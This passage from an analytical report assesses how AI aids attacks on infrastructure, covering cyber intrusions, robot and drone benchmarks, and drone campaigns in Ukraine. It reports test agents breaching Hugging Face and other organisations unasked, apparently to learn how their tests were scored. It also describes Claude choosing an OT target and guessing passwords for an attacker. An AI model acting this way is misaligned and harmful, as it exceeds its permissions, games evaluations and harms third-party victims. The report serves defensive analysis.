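In all these cases, people kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the attack. None of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious cases, so a more autonomous attack is not necessarily more harmful.

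Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. A study by Guru and colleagues of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. People used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, on 69 per cent of the accounts. On only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, did they use it to move between machines inside a victim's network, as an attacker usually must to get from the office network to the plant's. Most of these people therefore used AI more to prepare attacks than to carry them out.

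That may be changing. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. The rating scale is Anthropic's own, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also studied only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not represent all attackers who use AI.

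### A water utility in Monterrey

The clearest real case of an AI agent approaching a utility's OT comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. The security company Gambit recovered many of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help analyse those from a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, mostly attack scripts written by AI.

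The attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and summarise it in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for use inside a hacked network, and kept improving it as parts failed. It also built a system for controlling hacked computers, which went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. All of this relied on publicly known methods.

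In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to explore it. According to Dragos, the attacker had no earlier plan to target OT and showed no real knowledge of it. Claude found a server that passed data between the plant and the office and let staff monitor and control equipment. It identified the server as a possible way into the OT and rated it a valuable target, though the attacker had not asked it to look for a way in.

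Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the OT by any other route.

The attack therefore met the first condition, a foothold, but not the second, movement to the control systems. If a password had worked, the attacker would still have needed to learn what the equipment did. In PLCBench, the best model usually controlled a simulated process once it could change the right value, which suggests that a model could have helped with that too.

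Claude itself selected the target within the network, which went beyond carrying out steps a person had chosen. Dragos leaves open whether the attacker approved the password attempts, so the case falls somewhere between executing under supervision and pursuing a human's goal alone. The attack still involved human instruction, since a person had already broken into the utility and wanted to find out what was there.

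### Time and expertise, but no new technique

Dragos concludes that AI saved the attacker time and made up for a lack of expertise, but did not provide a new way to attack industrial equipment. It estimates that Claude cut days or weeks of programming to hours and identified the link to OT within hours of entering the network. The recovered files can show how long Claude took, but Dragos had to judge how long an unaided attacker would have needed. Dragos also says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that public discussion has sometimes exaggerated the danger.

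That restraint makes the assessment more credible, since a firm that sells industrial security could gain from alarming its customers. But Dragos also argues that firewalls, passwords and software updates, though necessary, will become less effective by themselves, and that utilities need to add OT network monitoring, which it sells. In Monterrey, an ordinary password stopped the attack, though monitoring would have mattered if one of Claude's guesses had been right.

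The lack of a new technique is only partly reassuring. Many criminals get into office networks, but few know much about industrial equipment, and one looking for data to sell might ignore a server like the one in Monterrey. An agent that points out such servers could turn some ordinary data thefts into attempted attacks on OT. Utilities might then face more attacks, even if each was no harder to stop.

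### The American warning of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that attackers were aiming AI-generated tools at industrial controllers (NSA, 2026). The joint warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), says that the attackers search the internet for poorly protected Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States. They then use AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring software, to read and change the controllers' stored values.

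The agencies think the attackers are probably studying particular sites and improving their tools so that they can cause disruption later. The agencies name no attacker or victim and report no disruption. They mention serious consequences, such as damaged equipment and safety incidents, only as possibilities. PLCBench showed that changing a stored value does not necessarily change the process.

The agencies also do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, or how much of the code it wrote. They say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" but give no measurements. The scripts use a free software library for communicating with Siemens controllers, so a competent programmer could probably have written something similar without AI. As the agencies describe it, AI helped people write tools that those people then used, which counts as advising.

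Some news reports went further than the agencies. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), could suggest that an AI system was choosing the steps in the attacks. TechRadar described attacks at an "unprecedented scale" and AI systems that could chain exploits together to take control of PLCs. The agencies' text gives no figures for the scale and describes no such AI system.

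Other reports connected the warning to the attacks on American water systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, wrote that the device in the warning had played a key role in those attacks. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, thought the warning appeared to extend the same campaign beyond water utilities, though he noted that it did not attribute the activity to anyone. The connection is possible, but the agencies did not make it. CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* pointed out that the warning does not mention Iran.

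Michael Garcia, a former senior official at CISA, said the warning was the first he had seen in which the agency reported an attacker using AI scripts against OT. He also noted that it recommended familiar defences, such as taking PLCs off the internet and controlling who can log in to them.

Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation", and that the second half would take few resources. PLCBench results support this claim only for the best model, GPT 5.5, and only when no safety system or operator is there to stop the attack. Frenos sells security tests for industrial systems, so Proctor has an interest in people taking the warning seriously.

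Two months later, what was publicly known about the activity had changed little. In a 22 October article, *Siemens S7 PLC Advisory AA26-231A* (2026), the consultancy Ampyx Cyber still described it as probing.

### The summer's water attacks

As of August 2026, US agencies had not publicly attributed that summer's attacks on water systems to AI. The attackers changed addresses and passwords on exposed PLCs, which can be done without AI.

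The attackers in the American incidents may have used AI-generated scripts, but this inference depends on two uncertain judgements by the same analyst, Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks. He suspects that the attackers at the British power station used such scripts, and he told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American incidents.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

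In 2026 AI agents under test also attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In the largest case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

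These incidents show that agents can attack an outside organisation without human instruction or hostility towards the victim. But they happened during cybersecurity tests, in which the agents were supposed to be hacking something, so it is harder to say how often agents doing ordinary office work would do the same. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were also seeking information, which would give them no obvious reason to cut off a town's water. An agent could still harm a utility by accidentally disrupting its equipment while looking for something else.

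### How to judge a claim that AI was involved

Evidence that an attacker used AI is often much better than evidence of how much difference it made. The most useful evidence is a record of the attacker's sessions with the model, because it can show what the attacker asked for, which actions the model selected and what failed. The Monterrey files are valuable for this reason. But even a good set of recovered files can be incomplete, because the attacker may have done other work by hand or on another computer.

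An AI developer's records can cover many victims at once, and they include operations whose files nobody else has found. But the records cover only that developer's models, and outsiders usually can't inspect them. They can also be misleading about results. If Claude tells its operator that it has stolen a working password, Anthropic's records will contain that claim whether or not it is true, so confirmation from the victim is important. The account used may not belong to the attacker either. The French-speaking activist worked for a month with access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

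The style of the code is weaker evidence. Language models tend to produce recognisable comments and layouts, but a person can imitate or remove these, and many ordinary programmers now use AI too. Even if a model wrote a script, a person may have chosen the target, corrected the code and run it.

A high request rate is good evidence of an AI agent only if there are also records of the system adapting to what it finds. Anthropic treats a rate of several requests per second as proof that GTG-1002 used an autonomous model. That rate rules out a person typing each request, but an ordinary program can work just as fast.

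An investigator can't show that AI made a difference without knowing what the same attacker could have done without it, and real incidents almost never provide that comparison. Forescout's experiment came closer, and its researchers conceded that a person might have done the job faster without AI. Even when there is strong evidence that an attacker used AI, claims that it saved weeks of work are usually estimates.

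The interests of whoever reports an attack also matter. Anthropic's reports reveal that criminals misuse its product, but they also advertise how capable it is, and the company argues that defenders need the same abilities. Security firms gain customers when people fear a new threat. Government agencies may have good intelligence that they cannot publish, but they also want operators to act on their warnings. A victim may prefer blaming advanced AI to admitting that it left a default password in place. Admissions that embarrass whoever makes them, such as a developer's disclosure that its own agents attacked someone, deserve more weight.

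Attackers can also use AI without leaving evidence that anyone will find. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no records with a developer, and investigators may recover only the finished script or nothing at all. The lack of a public finding that the attackers in the summer's water attacks used AI is therefore only weak evidence that they did not.

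## How well AI controls robots and drones

The AI-assisted intrusions of 2025 and 2026 took place on computers. An operation that also used robots would need machines that can work at a site with little help, and AI is much worse at this than at computer intrusion. It can fly drones and drive small vehicles well enough for everyday commercial use, but it often fails to handle objects, even in a laboratory. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI systems on 18 tasks with real robot arms, and the best succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its attempts. People steering the same types of arm succeeded every time.

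### Three layers of control

Most advanced robots run several programs at different speeds. The top-level program is a language model that decides what to do, such as opening a cabinet and then taking out a box. It may take several seconds per decision.

In the middle layer, another program turns each instruction into movements. This program can be a library of ready-made skills, such as grasping or walking to a point, or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which generates movements from camera images and a written instruction. It usually updates the movement at least several times a second. In a humanoid system from the American company Figure, the middle layer issues commands 200 times a second, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

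At the lowest level, a fast controller drives the motors and keeps the machine stable. On a legged robot it typically runs hundreds of times a second, because a fall develops quickly. For example, a rigid pole one metre tall with all its weight at the top, starting at rest with a lean of one degree, leans about 11 degrees a second later and hits the ground soon afterwards. A language model that takes three seconds to reply is too slow to keep a legged robot upright.

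The manufacturer normally supplies the bottom layer, so a walking robot can already walk when someone buys it. Recent AI models have improved the two upper layers, where most of the failures described in this section occur.

### When the link is slow or lost

The largest language models run in data centres, so a robot that depends on one needs a network connection, but the middle layer can run on site. In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of robots in everyday places, the movement software ran either on a remote server or on a laptop with a powerful graphics card.

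A delay matters more the faster the machine moves. In two seconds, a delivery robot travelling at 7 kilometres an hour covers about four metres, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 30. The machine therefore has to avoid obstacles using its own software.

If the link fails completely, a wheeled robot can stop and wait. Makers commonly program drones to hover, land or fly home. A machine can also finish a job it has already planned. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter completed 72 flights on Mars, where radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, too long for live control. But a robot that relies on a remote model to plan can't get a new plan without the link, and it is most likely to need one in an unfamiliar place.

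### Robot arms in independent tests

The tasks in RoboDojo included stacking bowls, packing a backpack and plugging in a charger. Each system attempted each task ten times. The best system was π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence. The runner-up succeeded in 7.2 per cent of its attempts. Results varied greatly between tasks. Two systems stacked the bowls in at least six of ten attempts, but none of the ten systems ever plugged in the charger. The human operators set a high standard because each had more than 1,500 hours of practice, but their perfect score shows that the arms could do the tasks.

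*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four vision-language-action models (VLAs) on a much easier job, moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The models were trained for the job on about 13 hours of demonstrations, and the person supervising each run did not know which model was in control. The best models took about seven times as long per item as a person steering the same robot arm. The supervisor had to stop the robot for safety in 2 to 19 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Arkhangelskiy works for a robotics company whose software ran the test, but the recordings of every run are public.

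Small changes to the set-up had large effects. When Arkhangelskiy moved a camera and a bin to the opposite side, one model's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) likewise describes these systems as more sensitive to camera viewpoint and the starting positions of objects than to lighting. This is a serious weakness for a robot that has to work at a new site, which nobody will have arranged to match its training.

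In September and October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested AI-controlled robots at 124 sites, including offices, homes, parks and factories. They made 5,699 comparisons, each between two AI systems attempting the same task under the same conditions. General-purpose language models did about as well as specialised vision-language-action models (VLAs), but none of the systems finished tasks reliably.

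The vision-language-action models (VLAs) did worse on the humanoid tasks, although the conditions were easier. Nguyen and colleagues gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded with the same robot in the same place as the test. No VLA completed any of the five tasks. On average, they got between 13 and 23 per cent of the way through a task.

### Language models directing robots

*Butter-Bench* tests the planning layer by itself. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing company Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a wheeled household robot and asked them to deliver butter. The task needs no robot hand, so poor grip can't explain a failure. The best model scored 40 per cent, and people averaged 95. According to the team's account, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the people steered the robot from a computer in the same way as the models. The models tested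 are now more than a year old, and later ones have improved quickly on some kinds of robot work.

The clearest improvement is in connecting to a robot and programming it. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic researchers, eight people in all with no expertise in robotics, tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

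Less than a year later, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 repeated most of the tasks by itself, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, gave the first instruction and approved commands. For the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 needed under 10 minutes in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch: Phase two*). Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the goal, but had too little control over where the ball went.

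The experiment had only three trials, and Anthropic was testing its own product, though it reported the failure openly. The experiment is good evidence that a non-engineer can now get an off-the-shelf robot running quickly, but much weaker evidence that the robot will then do anything delicate.

Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra look at camera images and choose each movement of two robot arms itself, while ordinary software converted its choices into motor commands. It succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 simulated attempts at RoboDojo's tasks. The best of the 40 specialised systems on the public leaderboard had reached 19.3 per cent, up from 8.8 per cent for the leader in July. Human operators manage 76 per cent in the same simulation.

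Only one model achieved this result. GPT-5.5, which did best at controlling industrial processes in PLCBench, succeeded in 0.9 per cent of its attempts in the robot-arm test, so a model that controls PLCs well evidently does not always control a robot arm well.

Astra's performance also varied widely between types of task. It succeeded in 31 per cent of open-ended tasks, such as picking out objects from a description, but in only 4 per cent of tasks that needed precision. In one attempt it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. The test limited the number of decisions and the amount of movement but not Astra's processing time, which would matter at a real site. Astra also received written task descriptions, which the specialised systems did not.

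When controlling real robot arms, Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe or unreasonable movements. Some damaged the equipment, though no one was hurt, and Zhang and colleagues stopped the trials.

Much of the difficulty seems to lie in judging where things are. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026), a Claude agent given exact positions from the simulator succeeded in 85 to 96 per cent of attempts on three sets of tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, frontier models in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) completed at most 5.5 per cent of tasks on one of those sets. The two studies used different software and conditions, so exact positions may not account for the whole difference. A robot at a real site would have such information only if someone had mapped the site and fixed everything in place.

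### Company demonstrations and robots at work

Companies report much higher success rates. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, collected claims like these:

- Physical Intelligence reported 95 per cent success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but an average of about 52 per cent on a set of harder challenges. Its robot also turned a key in a lock, about five times more slowly than a person, with no sign that it could open a different lock.
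- Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour in an unedited video. The company claimed 95 per cent accuracy, at about a quarter of a worker's speed.
- Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged cables into the front of a computer and removed them.
- Tesla's Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin, but did not walk anywhere with it.

These claims can all be true even though a Physical Intelligence model scored only 12.8 per cent in RoboDojo, because a company picks the task, trains the robot for it, often in the room where it is filmed, and decides which video to publish. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a robot can repeat a skill with new objects or in a new place unless someone has shown it doing so.

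Commercial use gives better evidence of how well AI controls robots. Dyna Robotics says its machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99 per cent met the quality standard. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99 per cent reliability for humanoids that insert connectors into battery packs. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the best warehouse robots are more than 99 per cent reliable.

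In each of these jobs, the robot does one thing in a place arranged to suit it. Other software and people also make up for the AI's mistakes. The warehouse company Nomagic surrounds its VLA with older software that catches errors, and its chief executive called 99.9 per cent reliability "the cost of being allowed in the building", as Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026) reports. A customer quoted on Physical Intelligence's website praises the gains from each new model but also mentions remote staff who step in to help the robots.

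An attacker's robot would have none of these advantages, because utilities arrange their sites for their own workers and install fences and locks to keep strangers out.

### Why long jobs fail

Small failure rates at each step compound over a long job. A robot that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step job about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a fifty-step job about 8 per cent of the time. To complete the ten-step job 95 per cent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 per cent of the time.

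Recovering from errors can greatly raise a robot's success rate. If the robot can retry a failed step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and it finishes the ten-step job about 98 per cent of the time. If only half of its failures allow a retry, it finishes about 77 per cent of the time.

A robot cannot retry after some failures, such as dropping a tool out of reach or falling down a bank. In PhAIL, Arkhangelskiy counted items lost outside the bins as permanent failures for this reason. Retries also help less when the cause of the failure stays the same. If a robot misses a handle because its camera is at an unfamiliar angle, it will probably miss again.

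Astra showed some ability to correct itself. Zhang and colleagues chose eight simple pick-up tasks that Astra could already do, then shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 centimetres. Astra adjusted well enough to complete three of them. That is impressive for a model with no special training in robotics, but too unreliable for a job with many steps.

Slow work also drains the battery. If a robot works seven times slower on its own than with a person steering it, as in PhAIL, a ten-minute job takes 70 minutes, more than half the time a good four-legged robot can run on one charge.

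### Drones fly well but see less well

Flying is easier to automate than handling objects, because a drone rarely touches anything and a small error in position seldom matters. Ordinary autopilots hold a drone steady and follow a route. Wing and Zipline deliver food by drone in parts of the United States, though only within small zones. Flyability, a Swiss company, sells a drone that can inspect boilers and mine shafts without a satellite signal and survive collisions with the walls.

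AI can outfly expert pilots under the right conditions. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their racing drone had beaten three human champions in 15 of 25 races. However, they had trained it for that track, and it relied on the surroundings looking the same as in training. The human pilots coped better with changed lighting and could often keep flying after a crash.

Recognising the right object at a real site is harder than reaching it. Rain, fog, glare and darkness hide details, and an object can look very different from an unfamiliar angle. Small drones can't carry a large computer, so they either run a smaller model or send images by radio to a larger one.

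Jamming can disrupt a drone's communications link and block the satellite signals that most drones use to find their position. A drone that navigates by camera can keep flying, but it depends even more on a clear view, so bad weather and jamming together are worse than either alone. Few public robot benchmarks measure how well a system copes with lost communications, and success rates from flights in clear weather without jamming are weak evidence of how a drone would perform at a defended site.

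### Batteries, doors and numbers in service

| Machine | Endurance | Speed or load | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | Two hours at best | Up to 15 km/h for some models | Battery and payload |
| Wheeled robot | 10 to 20 hours | About 7 km/h for delivery robots; Amazon's Proteus moves 400 kg at about 4 km/h | Rough ground, slopes and stairs |
| High-endurance flying drone | About two hours | Much faster than ground robots | Payload and weather |

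The endurance and speed figures come from Rivière and Denain's review of February 2026. They are close to the best available performance, and ordinary machines often do worse. Boston Dynamics lists a runtime of about 90 minutes and a payload of 14 kilograms for Spot, its four-legged robot. Zipline's delivery drone carries about 3.6 kilograms. A heavier load shortens a drone's flight, and any machine that has to return must keep enough power for the trip back.

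Legged robots can climb stairs, but doors are a problem for nearly all robots. Several have opened doors in research settings, but a locked door would stop most robots. The research robots that operated a lift took at least five times as long as a person. Commercial robots in hospitals and airports often avoid having to work the controls by connecting to the lifts electronically, which an intruder's robot could not do without access to the building's systems.

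Robots also need people to look after them. Nguyen and colleagues had more than 100 robots and hired up to 30 full-time staff to run them, reset the tasks and judge the results. A working fleet would not need all of this support, but people would still have to charge the robots, repair them and collect any that get stuck.

Money is less of an obstacle. Unitree's G1 humanoid costs about $13,500 and Figure's about $130,000. In the RoboColosseum test, no vision-language-action (VLA) model completed a single task on the G1.

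Capable robots are still scarce outside a few settings. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots in its warehouses, but most have limited autonomy. Caterpillar and Komatsu have supplied thousands of self-driving trucks to mines, most of them in remote areas. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, mostly from China. Shipments are a poor measure of useful work, because many humanoids go to laboratories, schools and shows.

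### Taking over someone else's robots

An attacker who buys robots can choose suitable machines and practise with them, but has to pay for them, transport them and get them past the fence. Taking over a robot already working at the site avoids those three problems. That robot may also be fully charged, have a map of the building and be able to open the doors, and staff are used to seeing it.

Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to take over robots. Many robots take commands through a phone app or the manufacturer's servers, and one mistake in either can expose every machine of the same type. In February 2026, The Verge reported that a man trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a game controller found he could reach about 7,000 other people's vacuums. He had used an AI coding tool to help. He reported the problem, and DJI said it had fixed it. In 2025, researchers described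 a flaw in several walking robots from one manufacturer that let someone nearby take full control. An infected robot could in principle have infected others within radio range.

An intruder who takes control of a robot is limited to what its hardware can do. A hijacked vacuum can drive around and film a room, but it can't turn a valve. In Booz Allen's plant test, a model gained control of a robotic arm, but the arm was fixed in one place. Industrial robots also often have emergency stops and speed limits, some of which work independently of the software an intruder would control.

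The simplest way to cause disruption with a hijacked fleet would be to stop it. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest warehouse outside Toronto with robots, and the site handles nearly half of the company's online orders nationwide. An intruder who halted those robots would delay deliveries without having to make the robots do anything difficult, much as the attackers at Nagoya stopped container traffic without touching the cranes.

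## Drone and robot attacks on infrastructure, and the human work behind them

Drones have destroyed bombers in Siberia, set refineries on fire and helped cut off power across Ukraine. Software kept the drones steady and flew some of them much of the way, but people chose the targets, got the drones within range and built replacements for the ones they lost. No public record shows AI planning and carrying out such an attack from start to finish.

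### Eighteen months to reach five air bases

On 1 June 2025, small drones flew out of wooden cabins on parked trucks and attacked Russian bombers, some more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, called this Operation Spiderweb. The targets were military, but the operation is the best-documented case of small drones attacking several distant, guarded sites on the same day.

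Forces News' *Op Spiderweb* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into how the SBU carried out the attack. Preparation took 18 months. A Ukrainian married couple living in Chelyabinsk, Russia, set up front companies, rented warehouses, bought vehicles and assembled about 150 drones. The SBU had given the couple polygraph tests, and it checked the truck drivers for links to Russia's security services. Experienced drone pilots trained for months and learned their targets only at the last minute. The couple drove to Kazakhstan four days before the attack.

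Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025) reports that the five drivers were civilians who thought they had been hired for a routine job. One of them saw a cabin roof shift and found the drones inside. He phoned his employer, who, with help from the head of the SBU, told him the drones were for monitoring wildlife. The driver believed it and repaired the roof. Another truck exploded on the road and killed its driver, which ended the attack on the fifth base.

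Russia held the four surviving drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb for more than a year. A Moscow court released them in September 2026 after prosecutors found the evidence insufficient, but the case is still open (Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026)). The drivers say they called the police and tried to shoot down the drones when they emerged (The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb attacks* (2026)).

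One call to the police to report suspicions could have ended the operation months earlier. It continued because people the driver trusted came up with an explanation on the spot and were lucky.

### What AI is said to have done

Ukraine says it launched 117 drones. President Zelensky said each had its own pilot. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that the pilots could steer from outside Russia over Russian mobile networks. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) quotes the SBU as saying that some drones lost their signal and finished the mission "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route".

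If that is accurate, software took over from some of the pilots partway through. The SBU also said the warheads went off automatically when these drones reached their designated targets, but it did not say how many drones did this or what damage they caused. An ordinary autopilot can also follow a planned route, so the phrase could describe anything from routine navigation to a program that recognised a bomber by itself.

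An early account, OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025), described the guidance system as AI-based. CSIS thinks AI probably helped the pilots but says that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. It attributes the success mainly to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics.

### Counting the bombers

Estimates of how many aircraft the drones hit differ by a factor of two, but estimates of how many they destroyed are similar. Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) cites a senior NATO official, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) cites two American officials. Janes, a defence-intelligence company, made its own count from satellite images and video.

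| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian officials | About 41 | At least 13 |
| NATO official | 40 | At least 10 to 13 |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Janes | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |

An independent count could miss some of the damage, because a hole in a wing may be harder to see from space than a burned-out bomber. But CSIS at one point describes all of the more than 40 aircraft as destroyed, over three times the number Janes could confirm.

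The financial estimates differ even more, by a factor of about 300. Ukraine's claim amounts to about $7 billion worth of aircraft, while Russian investigators put the damage at 2 billion rubles ($23.7 million), according to The Insider. Each government had an obvious reason to prefer its own figure.

By Janes' count, Ukraine launched about ten drones for every aircraft it destroyed. The operation was a major success, but even with 18 months of preparation and the support of a state intelligence service, it is known to have destroyed aircraft at only two of the five bases.

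### How many long-range drones get through

Russia and Ukraine also attack each other's energy systems with larger drones launched from their own territory. This removes the need for the smugglers and truck drivers, but it requires factories, launch crews and a steady supply of drones. The drones mostly follow routes people planned in advance.

Russia launched roughly 5,000 Shahed drones a month for much of 2025, and 15 to 20 per cent hit something, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October*. Launches have since increased. Ukraine's General Staff says Ukrainian forces shot down 4,859 of 6,473 strike drones in October 2026, or 75 per cent (UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026)). It claims they shot down 83 per cent of more than 1,900 drones in the week of 22 to 28 November (UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down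 83% of Russian drones*).

Those two percentages are not directly comparable, because the November figure includes decoys and the October one doesn't. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 drones that month, about 40 per cent of them decoys. A fairer comparison uses only the faster, jet-powered drones. Ukraine says it stopped 66 per cent of these in October and 77 per cent in the November week, so its defences may have improved, though one week of data is weak evidence.

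Even with 83 per cent stopped, about 46 drones a day got past the defences that week. Russia also fires missiles, which do much of the heaviest damage. On 3 November, a night of combined attacks hit energy facilities in ten regions and led to emergency power cuts, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 62 drones on November 3* (2026).

About 10 per cent of Ukraine's strike drones reach their targets, according to a figure from the British defence institute RUSI cited in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russia's defence minister claimed in December 2025 that his forces stopped 97 per cent. *Ukrainian drone strikes cost Russian oil industry over 12 billion*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, contrasts his claim with a count by the SBU, Ukraine's security service, of about 160 successful strikes on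 Russian oil sites in 2025.

Both claims could be true. Ukraine was launching an estimated 3,700 drones a month, and 3 per cent of that is about 110, or more than 1,300 a year. That would be enough for 160 successful strikes. An interception rate is therefore a poor measure of damage without the number of drones launched.

That number has risen steeply. Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down 15,800 drones in November 2026, including 1,441 in one night (Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026)). Nobody outside the ministry has verified the total.

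### Refineries against repair crews

Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?*, judged the damage to Russia's refining serious but probably not critical. Some commentators had said in autumn 2025 that the drones had knocked out 38 per cent of capacity. Reuters calculated that attacks and planned maintenance together had taken 20 per cent offline at the worst point, but that the amount of oil refined fell by only 6 per cent. Over the first ten months of 2025 it fell by 3 per cent, according to Business Day's *Russia using spare capacity to counter drone strikes* (2025).

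The gap arose because Russian refineries had been running well below full capacity. They started spare equipment while crews repaired the damage, usually within weeks. A claim about lost capacity can therefore greatly overstate the loss of fuel.

The campaign did more damage in 2026. *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (Vakulenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine attacked refineries 26 times in April and May, and that refining fell by up to 13 per cent. Output dropped below 4 million barrels a day in late May, then recovered to more than 4.5 million in early June. Vakulenko describes a race between Ukrainian drones and Russian repair teams.

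By July, Ukraine had hit all 30 of Russia's major refineries. Aris (2026), in *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart*, reports that the refineries could repair much of the damage fairly quickly. Some repairs take far longer, especially those that need imported parts. Ukraine's defence ministry says the most complex equipment takes six to eight months to repair (UA.News' *Ukraine has reduced oil refining in Russia by 30%* (2026)), though the ministry has an interest in making the damage sound lasting.

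Ukraine stepped up its attacks again in late October. Industry sources first told Reuters that the attacks had affected nine of 35 major refineries and cut refining capacity by about 30 per cent (Arab News' *Recent Ukrainian attacks have reduced Russia’s oil processing capacity by 30 percent*). HeadTopics' *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Cut Russian Refinery Output by 45 Percent* later reported 15 affected refineries and a 45 per cent fall in the amount of oil refined, but a November average only 5 to 10 per cent below September and October.

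The most likely explanation is that refineries had recovered during a two-week lull in October, so the 45 per cent figure compares a very bad week with a good one. The shortages are still real. Filling stations in several regions have limited sales, and Russia has bought fuel from abroad. But it took Ukraine well over a year of repeated attacks to get this far, and refining recovered whenever the attacks eased. A group with a few dozen drones and no factory to build more could start a fire and shut down one plant, but it could not stop a country from repairing its refineries.

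### Airports that close themselves

Drones can disrupt an airport without damaging anything. In September 2025, reports of drones stopped flights at Copenhagen for nearly four hours and at Oslo for about three. Munich closed on two consecutive nights in early October, and Brussels closed in November. Sightings at Gatwick, near London, disrupted about 1,000 flights in December 2018, and the police never found who was responsible.

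A drone in a jet engine could kill people, so an airport has to take a credible report seriously. The disruption comes from closing the runway as a precaution, much as it came from Colonial Pipeline's decision to shut down its own pipeline. Investigators never confirmed many of the European sightings, and a mistaken report can have the same effect as a real drone. Someone who only wants to delay flights therefore has little use for AI. The closures are also short, because flights resume once the sky seems clear.

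### Substations, drones and rifles

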